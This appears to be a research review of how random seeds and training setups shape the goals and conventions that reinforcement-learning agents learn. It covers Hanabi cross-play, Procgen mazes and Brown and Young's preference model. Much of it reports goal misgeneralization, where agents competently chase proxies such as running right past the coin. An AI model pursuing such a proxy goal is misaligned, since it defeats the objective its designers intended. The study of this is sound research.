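All four methods score about 24 in self-play, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. Seeds don't explain the whole gap, because each group of 12 runs combines four network architectures with three seeds each. Still, Hu and colleagues report that SAD agents failed with every other SAD agent, including those with the same architecture. They also report one comparison of runs that differed only in their seeds, in which a self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with the others. They had picked that agent for its good cross-play,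 so the typical drop was probably larger.

The same agent did much worse with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 9.15 points with it and 15.75 with an agent trained by Other-Play. Agents trained with the same algorithm may share habits that human players lack, so a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee that a strategy will work with other partners.

### Training methods that bring runs together

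Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. During training, it randomly relabels the game for each player in ways that leave the rules unchanged. In the lever game, it shuffles the nine equivalent levers, so two players who each choose one of them match only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is not shuffled, so both players can reliably choose it and earn 0.9, and every run learns to do so. This lowers the self-play score by 0.1 and raises the cross-play score by about 0.8.

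In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the colours. This rules out conventions that give one colour a special meaning, but not others. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works equally well however the colours are shuffled.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) goes further and removes the circularity that lets conventions form. In self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on the partner's policy, and both policies are still changing. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. In ten self-play runs, the agents learned to use the lamp as a code, but a lit lamp meant "dog" in some runs and "cat" in others. Pairs from different runs therefore earned or lost 10 points,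 depending on whether their codes matched.

Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy had made them, while assuming that future moves will come from the policy it is learning. If the fixed policy is random, a lit lamp carries no information about the animal, so Alice spends 5 points to show Bob the animal. The pair earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, and agents from separate runs earn the same when paired together.

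Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure has only one solution. The fixed policy determines what each player believes about the hidden cards. These beliefs determine the value of every possible last move, which determines the values of the moves before it, and so on back to the start. The method then gives each move a probability that depends only on its value, so equally good moves get equal probabilities and no tie has to be broken at random. The proof requires players to take turns, so in a game with simultaneous moves, such as the lever game, the programmer first has to put the moves in some order.

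At the first level of the method, agents use only the literal content of hints. At the second, they interpret past moves as if first-level agents had made them, and later levels continue in the same way, which reintroduces conventions in a controlled order. With five runs per method, the first level scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, the fourth scored 24.10 and 23.76, and Other-Play, on the same network, scored 24.14 and 21.77. Fourth-level agents thus scored about three points higher than agents that ignored conventions, and still played almost as well with agents from other runs as with those from their own. The small remaining gap between self-play and cross-play may come from imperfect training, since the proof assumes exact calculations.

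A more recent agent, R3D2, comes close to this result with ordinary self-play. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, trained it with three seeds and found that its two-player cross-play was "on par" with its self-play. They credit two changes. First, R3D2 receives the game state as text, whereas earlier agents received a long string of bits, so swapping two colours changes only a few words. Second, its network reads a description of each possible action and scores how well that action fits the situation, whereas earlier networks had a fixed output for every action. An agent with only the first change did better in cross-play than the original agent, but not as well as R3D2.

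Three seeds give only three pairs of runs, so this result doesn't prove that every run learns the same strategy. R3D2's cross-play scores also fell below its self-play scores in games with more players. The runs may also have learned similar conventions because the part of the network that reads text starts from the weights of a small pretrained language model. Sudhakar and colleagues found that R3D2 learned faster with pretrained weights than with random ones, but they didn't establish whether the pretrained weights also made the runs more alike. Either way, R3D2 shows that self-play doesn't always produce incompatible strategies.

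### Different conventions, same goal

In Hanabi, the seed helps determine which of several conventions with the same score the agents learn, but this doesn't show that it changes their goals. Two SAD agents that score 2.52 together each score about 24 with their own partners, over thousands of different deals. "Earn points" describes this play better than any particular convention does. The agents fail together because they misread each other's hints.

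The lamp game is another example. When Alice and Bob come from runs with opposite codes, they lose 10 points, just as they would if one of them were trying to lose. Pairing each with a partner who uses the same code restores the 10 points. A low cross-play score is therefore evidence of different strategies, but not of different goals.

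## Can the seed alone change the goal an agent learns?

The seed alone can change the goal an agent learns, at least in a very simple maze. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. When they offered the agents a green line and a yellow gem instead, many went to the line and others to the gem, and most did so competently. In contrast, Langosco and colleagues, who first demonstrated goal misgeneralization, had found that agents in larger games learned the same wrong goal across seeds. The seed may matter mainly when two goals are about equally easy to learn, which would explain both results, but neither team tested this.

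### Wrong goals that recurred across seeds

Langosco and colleagues altered three Procgen games, one of them in two ways, so that pursuing a proxy for the intended goal worked well in training but badly in testing.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agents pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin always at the right-hand end | coin anywhere | the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | cheese in the upper right corner | cheese anywhere | the corner |
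| Maze with line | a yellow line anywhere | a yellow gem and a red line | the yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | keys |

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. When the coin was somewhere else, they still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Memorized levels are an unlikely explanation, because the agents trained on far more levels than the usual 200 or 500.

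In the maze with the line, the agents went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 test episodes, excluding episodes in which the red line blocked the way to it. In keys and chests, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key was a good way to open chests when keys were scarce, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest when there were more keys than they needed. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

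In the corner maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and made the region larger from one training run to the next. Going to the corner then no longer always led to the cheese, but the agents kept relying on location as a proxy until the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region. It often, but not always, went to the corner, and parts of the network tracked the cheese's position. An agent's learned goal can therefore combine the corner and the cheese, and two agents could differ only in how much weight they give each.

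Langosco and colleagues report that the misgeneralized behaviour was "consistent across multiple random seeds", but not how many seeds they used. The number matters. If a share q of all runs would learn some other goal, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

The consistency across runs is good evidence that these proxies were the usual outcome, but it can't rule out that an occasional seed leads to a different goal. If one run in ten learned a different goal, five runs would have a 59% chance of missing it, and it would take 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

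### How many levels it takes to teach the difference

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test. Higher percentages reduced the misses further.

It is a little surprising that 2% was enough, because ignoring the coin in so few levels barely reduces an agent's return. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can earn less than pursuing the intended objective. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose it stops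 at some policy whose return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may be the one that pursues the proxy perfectly.

When the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels, an agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 2% of the maximum return. The theorem proves only that training can end at the proxy, and in CoinRun it mostly didn't.

In some other games, the same share of levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended objective was too small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid mazes modelled on the earlier ones. In a corner maze and a version of keys and chests, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended objective. In a third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The agents that failed did well on ordinary levels and scored well on the proxy in the test levels, so they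 had learned the wrong goal rather than lacked skill.

### Two proxies in the same run

A single run can also produce more than one proxy. In PPO, the policy is the actor, and a second output of the network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each position. PPO uses these estimates to calculate advantages. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

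They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. An actor that shared the critic's target would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

In the wall experiment, the actor had learned "move right" and the critic something closer to "reach the wall". Both proxies fitted the training levels, where the agent could never get past the wall. The critic's estimates help to train the actor, but the two still learned different proxies, so a critic with the right target wouldn't guarantee an actor with the right goal. They also had the same seed and the same experience, so even within one run the reward didn't determine which proxy was learned. Different seeds could plausibly lead to different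 proxies, but the experiment didn't compare seeds.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

All these cases count as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is pursuing something. The formal test that Langosco and colleagues use compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the agent is trying to earn some reward R. Each possible reward gets a prior probability η(R), and the explanation as a whole gives the path the probability

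p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R).

The other is that the path comes from a "device", a fixed rule d with no aim. Summing over all such rules gives

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d).

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the test and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device.

These probabilities were calculated in a small grid world, where the possible goals were the accessible squares, all equally likely beforehand. A goal-directed agent takes the best step towards its goal square, apart from some random mistakes. A device reacts in a fixed way to whatever is directly in front of it, whether an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal. Walking straight to the goal's old location is easy to explain if that square is the agent's goal and hard to explain with fixed reactions, so an agent that did this was rated almost certainly goal-directed, unlike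 the agent that had only memorized a route.

The paths in this calculation came from scripts written to imitate each kind of behaviour, not from trained networks. It shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. The claim that the CoinRun agents pursue a goal is a judgement based on watching them play, but it is fairly safe given how well they avoid the enemies.

The same formalism could in principle compare agents trained with different seeds. Bayes's rule turns an agent's path τ into a probability for each possible goal R, η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R). If two agents' paths made different goals probable, the agents would have different learned goals under the formal definition. Langosco and colleagues didn't apply this method to trained agents, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a simpler test in which agents chose between two objects.

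### A hundred agents and a yellow line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with the second maze variant and the original code. Their agents also went for the yellow gem, whatever the seed, but the researchers noticed a flaw in the test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the red line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They call the original result "relatively weak" because an agent that can't see the red line isn't choosing colour over shape.

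They therefore built a simpler maze. It was always 5 by 5 and had no dead ends, so an agent could reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours, so that the line and the gem were exactly the same yellow. A test episode ended when the agent reached either object. Training one agent took about 40 GPU-minutes, compared with 40 GPU-hours in the original, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

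The researchers trained the first 100 agents for 10 million steps each and tested them all on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured competence by the average length of an episode. A trained agent took 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. They measured an agent's preference by the share of mazes in which it reached a given object first.

A full preference doesn't show up as 100%, because an agent on its way to one object may step on the other by accident. To find out how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze, and the agent stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time. They therefore counted 80% as a full preference. If an agent heads for the line in a share s of the mazes and for the gem in the rest, it reaches the line first in about

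0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

of them. A result of 50% means that it heads for each object half the time, which is also what an agent that simply went to the nearer one would do. With 1,000 mazes, the standard error of such a percentage is at most 1.6 points, so luck in the test can't turn one preference into the other.

In the test with a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem. Several were just as competent but had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested the same 100 agents with a green line instead of the red one. Most remained competent, but many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some lost their competence.

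With the red-line test alone, nearly every seed would have appeared to produce the same goal, "go to the yellow object". The agents did differ, but this only became visible in the green-line test. Langosco and colleagues tested their agents only with a red line, so the consistency they saw in this maze may be partly due to their choice of test.

### Which colour the agents were looking for

People see a yellow line as one colour, but the agents receive three separate grids of numbers, for the red, green and blue in each pixel. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find the yellow line by looking for high values in the red grid, the green grid, or both. All three methods earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the agent learns.

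Against a black background, a red line is visible only in the red grid and a green line only in the green grid, while a yellow gem is visible in both. Take an agent that relies on the green grid. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, it sees only the gem and goes there, so it seems to care about colour. Offered a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both, and if it goes to the line, it seems to care about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that much of the apparent choice between colour and shape was really an arbitrary choice of colour channel. (The explanation needs one more ingredient. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so something else, presumably shape, must tip that choice towards the line.)

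The original mazes had textured backgrounds, which contain more of some colours than others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why the red line had not divided the agents as the green line had. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them 14 tests. The results with red and green lines now looked much more alike. When given a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference and had probably learned to use both channels. The agents that preferred red lost some competence, unlike those that preferred green. The colours of the walls or the mouse may explain this difference.

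If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, because both preferences come from giving little weight to the red grid. Across the 100 agents, the two preferences were strongly related, with one accounting for 56% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.56). Measurement error explains very little of the remaining 44%, because each test used 1,000 mazes. Some agents clearly did not fit the explanation. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned to put shape before colour.

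Another group of agents fits the explanation even less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel carries information about the line. They expected no goal misgeneralization because the agents had no choice of channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half the agents pursued the line and half the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this. In other tests, these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they took them for walls. Some agents might have avoided the yellow line because of its green component, but that is a guess. This result is the study's best candidate for a real split between seeds that lead agents to pursue a colour and seeds that lead them to pursue a shape.

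### One agent in 512

Because these tests gave some odd results, Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rare results. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three color channels, so the agents could learn the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and recorded its preference and competence for each pair, which gave 22 numbers per agent.

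Of the 512 agents, only Agent-439 was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The others preferred the line, had no strong preference, or lost competence. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one and apparently ignored the blue channel. Agent-2505 was highly competent in every test and had no colour preference. Agent-2875 did worse than random play when both lines were red, green or blue, so its unusual behaviour was a loss of competence.

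Agent-439's preference was real, since it held across 1,000 mazes, but how often such agents occur is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 0.005% to 1.1%, or from one agent in 20,000 to one in 90. Even if the rate were exactly one in 512, a second batch of 512 agents would contain no such agent 37% of the time, and a batch of 100 would contain none 82% of the time.

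The search was also likely to turn up some agent that looked unusual. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used several outlier-detection tools and sorted the agents by many measures, without deciding beforehand what would count as unusual. In any group of 512 agents, one has to be the most extreme on each measure. They dismiss one of their own finds for a similar reason. Agent-6406 preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but by margins small enough to be accidental. A fair estimate of how common agents like Agent-439 are would need a new batch of seeds and a single test chosen in advance.

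They suggest that large AI models might have rare outliers too, and point to differences between BERT language models trained with different seeds. Their own experiment can't show whether this is true, and they doubt that anyone could afford to retrain the largest models enough times to find out.

### Weights or mazes?

The seed in these experiments changed both the network's initial weights and the mazes the agent trained in, so either could have caused the differences between agents. In the usual Procgen experiment, every run uses the same training mazes.

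The agents still split between red and green when the backgrounds were black, so an unlucky set of backgrounds is an unlikely cause. With textured backgrounds, an agent that happened to train on many reddish ones might have learned to rely on the green channel, but no maze with a black background could favour a channel in this way. The result doesn't show whether the initial weights, the layouts or the order of the mazes decided the outcome.

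In one supervised experiment, changing the order of the training data was enough to change how well a network generalized. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports training image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. All runs of a given network started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their batches of training images. In the two set-ups that generalized best, most of the five seeds did well on all three out-of-distribution tests, but one or two did much worse on all of them. Five seeds are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the starting weights can't have caused the gap.

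To find out which source of randomness affects the goal, researchers could train agents on every combination of several starting networks and several maze sequences. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used such a design in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* for 270 small networks that classify strings of parentheses, with five seeds for the weights and three for the order of the data. The design would be practical in the 5-by-5 maze, where each agent takes 40 GPU-minutes.

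### A new goal or a new way of seeing?

A critic can object that all the agents in this study had the same goal, reaching the line, and that the seed only changed the feature they used to recognize it. On this view, an agent that relies on the green channel walks away from a red line because it doesn't detect the line.

An agent's learned goal is, by definition, the objective that best describes what it competently pursues. "Go to the line" is a poor description of an agent that heads straight for a gem when the line is red. "Go to whatever is bright in the green channel" accounts for that choice and for everything the agent did in training. An agent that relies on the red channel needs a different description, so the two agents have different goals under the tests, which identify goals by behaviour. Asking what the agents "really" wanted beyond this would require a different definition,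 and there is no obvious place in these small networks to look for the answer.

The critic still has a point about what kind of goal changed. If a filter turned every red object green before the picture reached the agent, the green-channel agent could see the line. No such filter would make a mouse that heads for the corner turn towards the cheese, because its target is a place, not an object. The colour study shows that the seed can change which objects an agent pursues. Nobody has shown that, in levels where both goals earn the same reward, changing the seed can make a mouse seek the cheese instead of the corner, or a CoinRun agent pursue the coin instead of running right.

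### When seeds agree and when they split

The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is to suppose that the network learns whichever proxy is easier to learn, and that the seed randomly changes how easy each one is. Let Δ be how much easier one proxy is than the other on average, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference across seeds. If the difference is normally distributed, the network learns the proxy that is easier on average in a fraction Φ(Δ/σ) of runs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ is zero, the network learns each proxy in half of the runs. If Δ equals σ, it learns the easier one in 84% of runs, and if Δ equals 3σ, in 99.9%. This model is an illustration, and neither study measured Δ or σ.

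In CoinRun, "move right" probably has a large advantage over "go to the coin", because moving right is useful from the first step of every level, while going to the coin requires the network to learn what a coin looks like. That would explain why Langosco and colleagues found that nearly all seeds ended with the same proxy. On a black background, a yellow line looks exactly the same in the red grid and the green grid, so neither channel should have much of an advantage, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a roughly even split. The cascade that Nagarajan and colleagues described for scores could then determine which channel each agent learns to use. An agent that happens to react to green first finds the line more often by using green, and training strengthens that reaction.

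Evidence from other kinds of networks supports both parts of this account. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes networks trained on an easy feature and a hard one. A simple readout of the untrained network could detect the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but could not detect the hard one, so a feature can have an advantage before training starts. The network then learned the easy feature first, even when the hard one was a more reliable guide to the right answer, though in that case the hard feature later overtook it. When the easy feature was more reliable, it suppressed the hard one.

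The best evidence that different seeds lead to different rules when the rules are nearly tied comes from small language models. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models to turn statements into questions, using the same 50 seeds for each version of the training data. The training questions fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main one. The rules differ on a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second gives a grammatical question. Qin and colleagues changed which rule the models favoured by varying extra sentences that the models only had to copy. When none of these sentences had a clause interrupting the main one, as "who doesn't sing" does here, none of the 50 seeds led to the grammatical rule. When all of them did, the models strongly favoured that rule.

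With a mixture of sentences, the results differed by seed. Some runs settled near 100% on the sentences that distinguish the rules, others settled near 0%, and the rest kept oscillating. All of them were perfect on ordinary test questions. The near-tie account predicts this pattern, although these models learned to predict words, not to earn a reward, and a grammatical rule isn't a goal. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their one-layer networks never learned to check that parentheses were properly nested, whatever the seed, but networks with two or three layers could learn either that rule or a simpler one that only counted the parentheses, depending partly on the seed.

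This account can easily become circular. If the only evidence that a proxy was easier to learn is that most agents learned it, the account explains nothing. It needs a separate measure of ease, such as how quickly agents learn each goal when it is the only one rewarded. Intuition is a poor substitute, because the feature agents prefer can differ between experiments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) predicts agents' preferences from their training, but used only one seed per agent. In its mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had seen.

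CoinRun could test the near-tie account directly. Placing the coin randomly in some training levels makes "move right" less successful, so its advantage should disappear when the share of such levels is somewhere between 0% and 2%. If the account is right, some seeds at that share should produce agents that go for the coin, and others should produce agents that run past it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on both sides of such a threshold in their own mazes, with eight seeds in the corner maze, but they report returns averaged over the seeds. An intermediate average could mean that every agent reaches the cheese half the time, or that half the agents always reach it and the rest never do.

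## Can the learned goal be predicted from the training setup?

In simple mazes, the learned goal can largely be predicted from the training setup. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes and built a model that predicts, from an agent's training alone, which of two objects it will go to. For agents with a clear preference, the model's predictions were right about 79% of the time. But they trained each agent with only one seed, so the seed may account for some of the errors. Another approach is to change the training so that only the intended objective works. Minimax-regret training does this by searching for levels in which a proxy fails, even when they are very rare.

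Before these experiments, Langosco and colleagues had expected agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended objective, either because they use simpler features or because they bring success more often. A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a geometric argument for expecting simple goals. A simple goal constrains few of the network's weights, so many different networks pursue it, and training is more likely to end at one of them. A reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. The post reports no experiments, but Brown and Young's results support the reader's point.

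### A ranking for each agent

Brown and Young used 8-by-8 mazes with randomly placed walls and one goal object. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, giving 12 possible goals. An agent earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Twelve agents each trained on one of these goals for 3 million steps with PPO. Copies of these agents then each trained for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals, giving 96 more agents. The remaining 190 agents trained with a distractor in the maze, a second object that did not affect the reward.

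In the test, every agent faced mazes with two objects. The researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, so there were 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

They first checked whether an agent's choices were consistent with one another. For each agent, they gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B was

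P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

The scores, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. This figure excludes pairs where the agent chose the two objects almost equally often.

So an agent's choices follow a fairly stable ranking, even among objects it never saw in training. This doesn't show that the training setup determines the ranking, because the scores would do just as well on this test if each seed produced a different ranking.

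### Salient features and early goals

The rankings depended on training, though not only on the most recent goal. Some features had much more influence than others, a property that Brown and Young call salience. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but this depended on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black was the least salient feature, probably because the walls were black.

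Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross learned to go for crosses, but it kept its strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. A likely reason is that the first agent already went to red objects, so it reached red crosses from the start and training had little to correct. The learning curves fit this explanation. An agent's return often dropped when its goal changed, but not in some cases where it already pursued a feature of the new goal.

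### A model with ten numbers

Brown and Young call their model latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, w, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object is a list φ of zeros and ones that marks its features, and its value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw.

S is the saliency matrix, a ten-by-ten table. Its diagonal entries set how salient each feature is. The other entries allow for confusion between features, so that training on one can raise or lower the value of another. Reaching neither object has a value of 0, and the probability of each outcome is proportional to e^v, where v is its value. Between two objects, this gives the formula above with values in place of scores.

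The model then imitates training. It adjusts w by small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal, with a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number τ, that keeps this probability from reaching 1. The size and direction of each step are given by the gradient

(1 − τv) × σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × Sᵀφ,

where v is the value of the goal, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v) is the probability of reaching it, and Sᵀφ is a fixed direction that depends on the goal's features. The first factor becomes zero when v = 1/τ, so the goal's value settles at this target. If v₀ was the goal's value before training and w₀ the starting list, training ends at

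w = w₀ + (1/τ − v₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² × Sᵀφ.

Geometrically, all the lists w that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, called a hyperplane, and training moves w to the nearest point on it. Each stage of training therefore makes the smallest change that gives the new goal its target value. Anything the agent learned earlier stays in place unless it affects that value. (With a distractor in the maze, the steps also depend on the distractor's features, and the formula no longer holds exactly.)

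Suppose the saliency is 2 for every shape and 1 for every colour, no features are confused, the target value is 5, and w starts at zero. The agent trains on a red cross. The direction Sᵀφ has a 2 for "cross" and a 1 for "red", so its squared length is 2² + 1² = 5. The formula multiplies this direction by 5/5 = 1, so w ends at 2 for "cross" and 1 for "red". Each feature's contribution to an object's value is its weight times its saliency, which is 2 × 2 = 4 for "cross" and 1 × 1 = 1 for "red". The red cross is therefore worth 5, as required, while a black cross is worth 4 and a red ring is worth 1.

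The agent chooses a black cross over a red ring with probability 1/(1 + e^−3), or about 95%. If the two saliencies were equal, each feature would contribute 2.5 and the agent would choose each object half the time. A feature with twice the saliency of the other contributes four times as much, because saliency affects both how much the agent learns about a feature and how much weight that learning has in the choice. With the values Brown and Young fitted to their agents instead of these round numbers, the same calculation gives about 89%.

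The example also reproduces the effects of a second stage of training, in which the same agent trains on a red ring. The agent already values the ring at 1 because it is red, so training has to add only 4, split in the same proportion as before, with 3.2 for the ring shape and 0.8 for red. The agent ends with 4 for crosses, 3.2 for rings and 1.8 for red. It would still choose a black cross over a black ring 69% of the time, even though it trained on the ring last. If it had trained on the ring first, it would choose the black ring 69% of the time.

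If the first goal had been a blue cross, the two goals would have shared no features. The ring would have gained the full 4 points, and the order would have made no difference. Similarly, Brown and Young observed that order strongly affected their agents when the goals shared a feature, but had little effect otherwise.

The fitted matrix also shows which shapes the network confuses. Training on a filled diamond raised the value of a filled circle, which had never been a goal, but barely changed the value of a hollow diamond. Whether a shape was filled seems to have affected these agents' learned values more than its outline did.

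### How good the predictions are

The full model uses one set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. The table compares its errors with those of simpler versions. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies of three outcomes (reaching one object, the other, or neither). A loss of 0 is a perfect match. For the held-out loss, Brown and Young fitted the model to three quarters of the training setups and tested it on the rest.

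| Prediction | Loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Last goal only | 0.204 | 0.207 |
| No confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.179 |
| All goals, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.155 |
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 |
| Feature values fitted to each agent's choices | 0.125 | |
| Object values fitted to each agent's choices | 0.092 | |

The last two rows are lower bounds, found by fitting values to each agent's observed choices instead of predicting those values from its training. No model that adds up feature values can do better than 0.125, and no model that gives each object a fixed value can do better than 0.092. The full model gets about 89% of the way from blind guessing to the 0.125 bound.

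Ignoring the earlier goal makes the predictions much worse, while ignoring the order of the goals makes them only slightly worse, so order explains little of the overall variation in preferences. The model also works on kinds of training it was not fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one goal, its loss on agents with two goals was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for blind guessing.

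The 79% figure from the start of this section counts only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. The version of the model that uses only the last goal was right 72% of the time. When episodes in which the agent reached no object are also counted, the full model was right 88% of the time.

### One seed per agent

Brown and Young trained one agent per setup, using a single seed for each, and this is the main limit on what their results can show about seeds. When the model mispredicts an agent, we can't tell whether the model is wrong about the effect of that training setup or the seed led to an unusual agent.

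The results put a rough upper limit on the seed's influence. Within each agent, the model's values account for 70% of the variance in the object scores (R² = 0.699). The remaining 30% includes the effects of the seed, the model's errors and noise in the scores. Overall, the seed therefore influences preferences in these mazes less than the features and the training history do.

This ceiling is an average, so the seed could still determine the outcome in some setups, as it did with the yellow goal that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used. If seeds split evenly between two preferences, the best single prediction would be that an agent chooses each option half the time, which would be wrong for almost every agent. Brown and Young's goals were never yellow, so their experiment may have had fewer such splits.

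They argue that the symmetries between their many training setups partly make up for the missing seeds. Red and blue, for example, each use one colour channel, so an agent trained on a red cross and one trained on a blue cross have in effect done the same task with different seeds. The fitted saliencies of red and blue are close, as this symmetry requires, but they are averages over many agents, and comparing the agents pair by pair would show more about the seed's effect. This symmetry gives 20 such pairs among the 108 agents trained without distractors, 4 with one goal and 16 whose second goal was black.

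Training each of the 12 one-goal agents with 20 seeds would give a clearer answer. This would take 240 runs, fewer than Brown and Young have already done. The spread of results across seeds would measure the seed's effect, and the difference between the average result and the prediction would measure the model's error.

### Shape in one maze, colour in another

Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to their convolutional network, a type of image network that earlier work found to favour shape. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Procgen agents that preferred a yellow gem to a red line also used a convolutional network, although a different one.

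The images also differed in resolution. The Procgen agents saw the whole maze in 64 by 64 pixels, so each square in a 25-by-25 maze was at most about 2.6 pixels wide. At that size, a line and a gem would have almost the same shape, but their colours may still be distinguishable. In Brown and Young's mazes, each square was 16 pixels wide.

Image size isn't the whole explanation either. The agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze could see the shapes, but most still went for the gem, largely because of the colour channels. The studies also used different shapes, and Brown and Young's own agents preferred colour to shape when the shape was a diamond. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train both networks on both kinds of image.

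Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied what the agent sees while keeping the task the same. In their maze with the cheese on a dish, the agent receives separate grids marking the positions of the walls, mouse, cheese and dish. The main experiments used six identical copies of the dish grid to make the dish more prominent. With only one copy, agents from ordinary training were fairly likely to learn to go for the cheese, even when few training levels placed the cheese and dish apart. Extra copies made them much more likely to go for the dish. The reward was the same throughout, so the way the input represented the dish helped determine the learned goal.

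The version with one copy would also be a good test of the seed's effect. If the cheese is on the dish in every training level, the two grids are identical and nothing in the setup favours either object, so only chance determines which one an agent pursues when they are apart.

### Training that removes the ambiguity

A designer who doesn't know which proxy an agent will learn can try to make every proxy fail in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels largely did this, but the designer had to know that the coin's position was the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method that automatically searches for levels where proxies fail.

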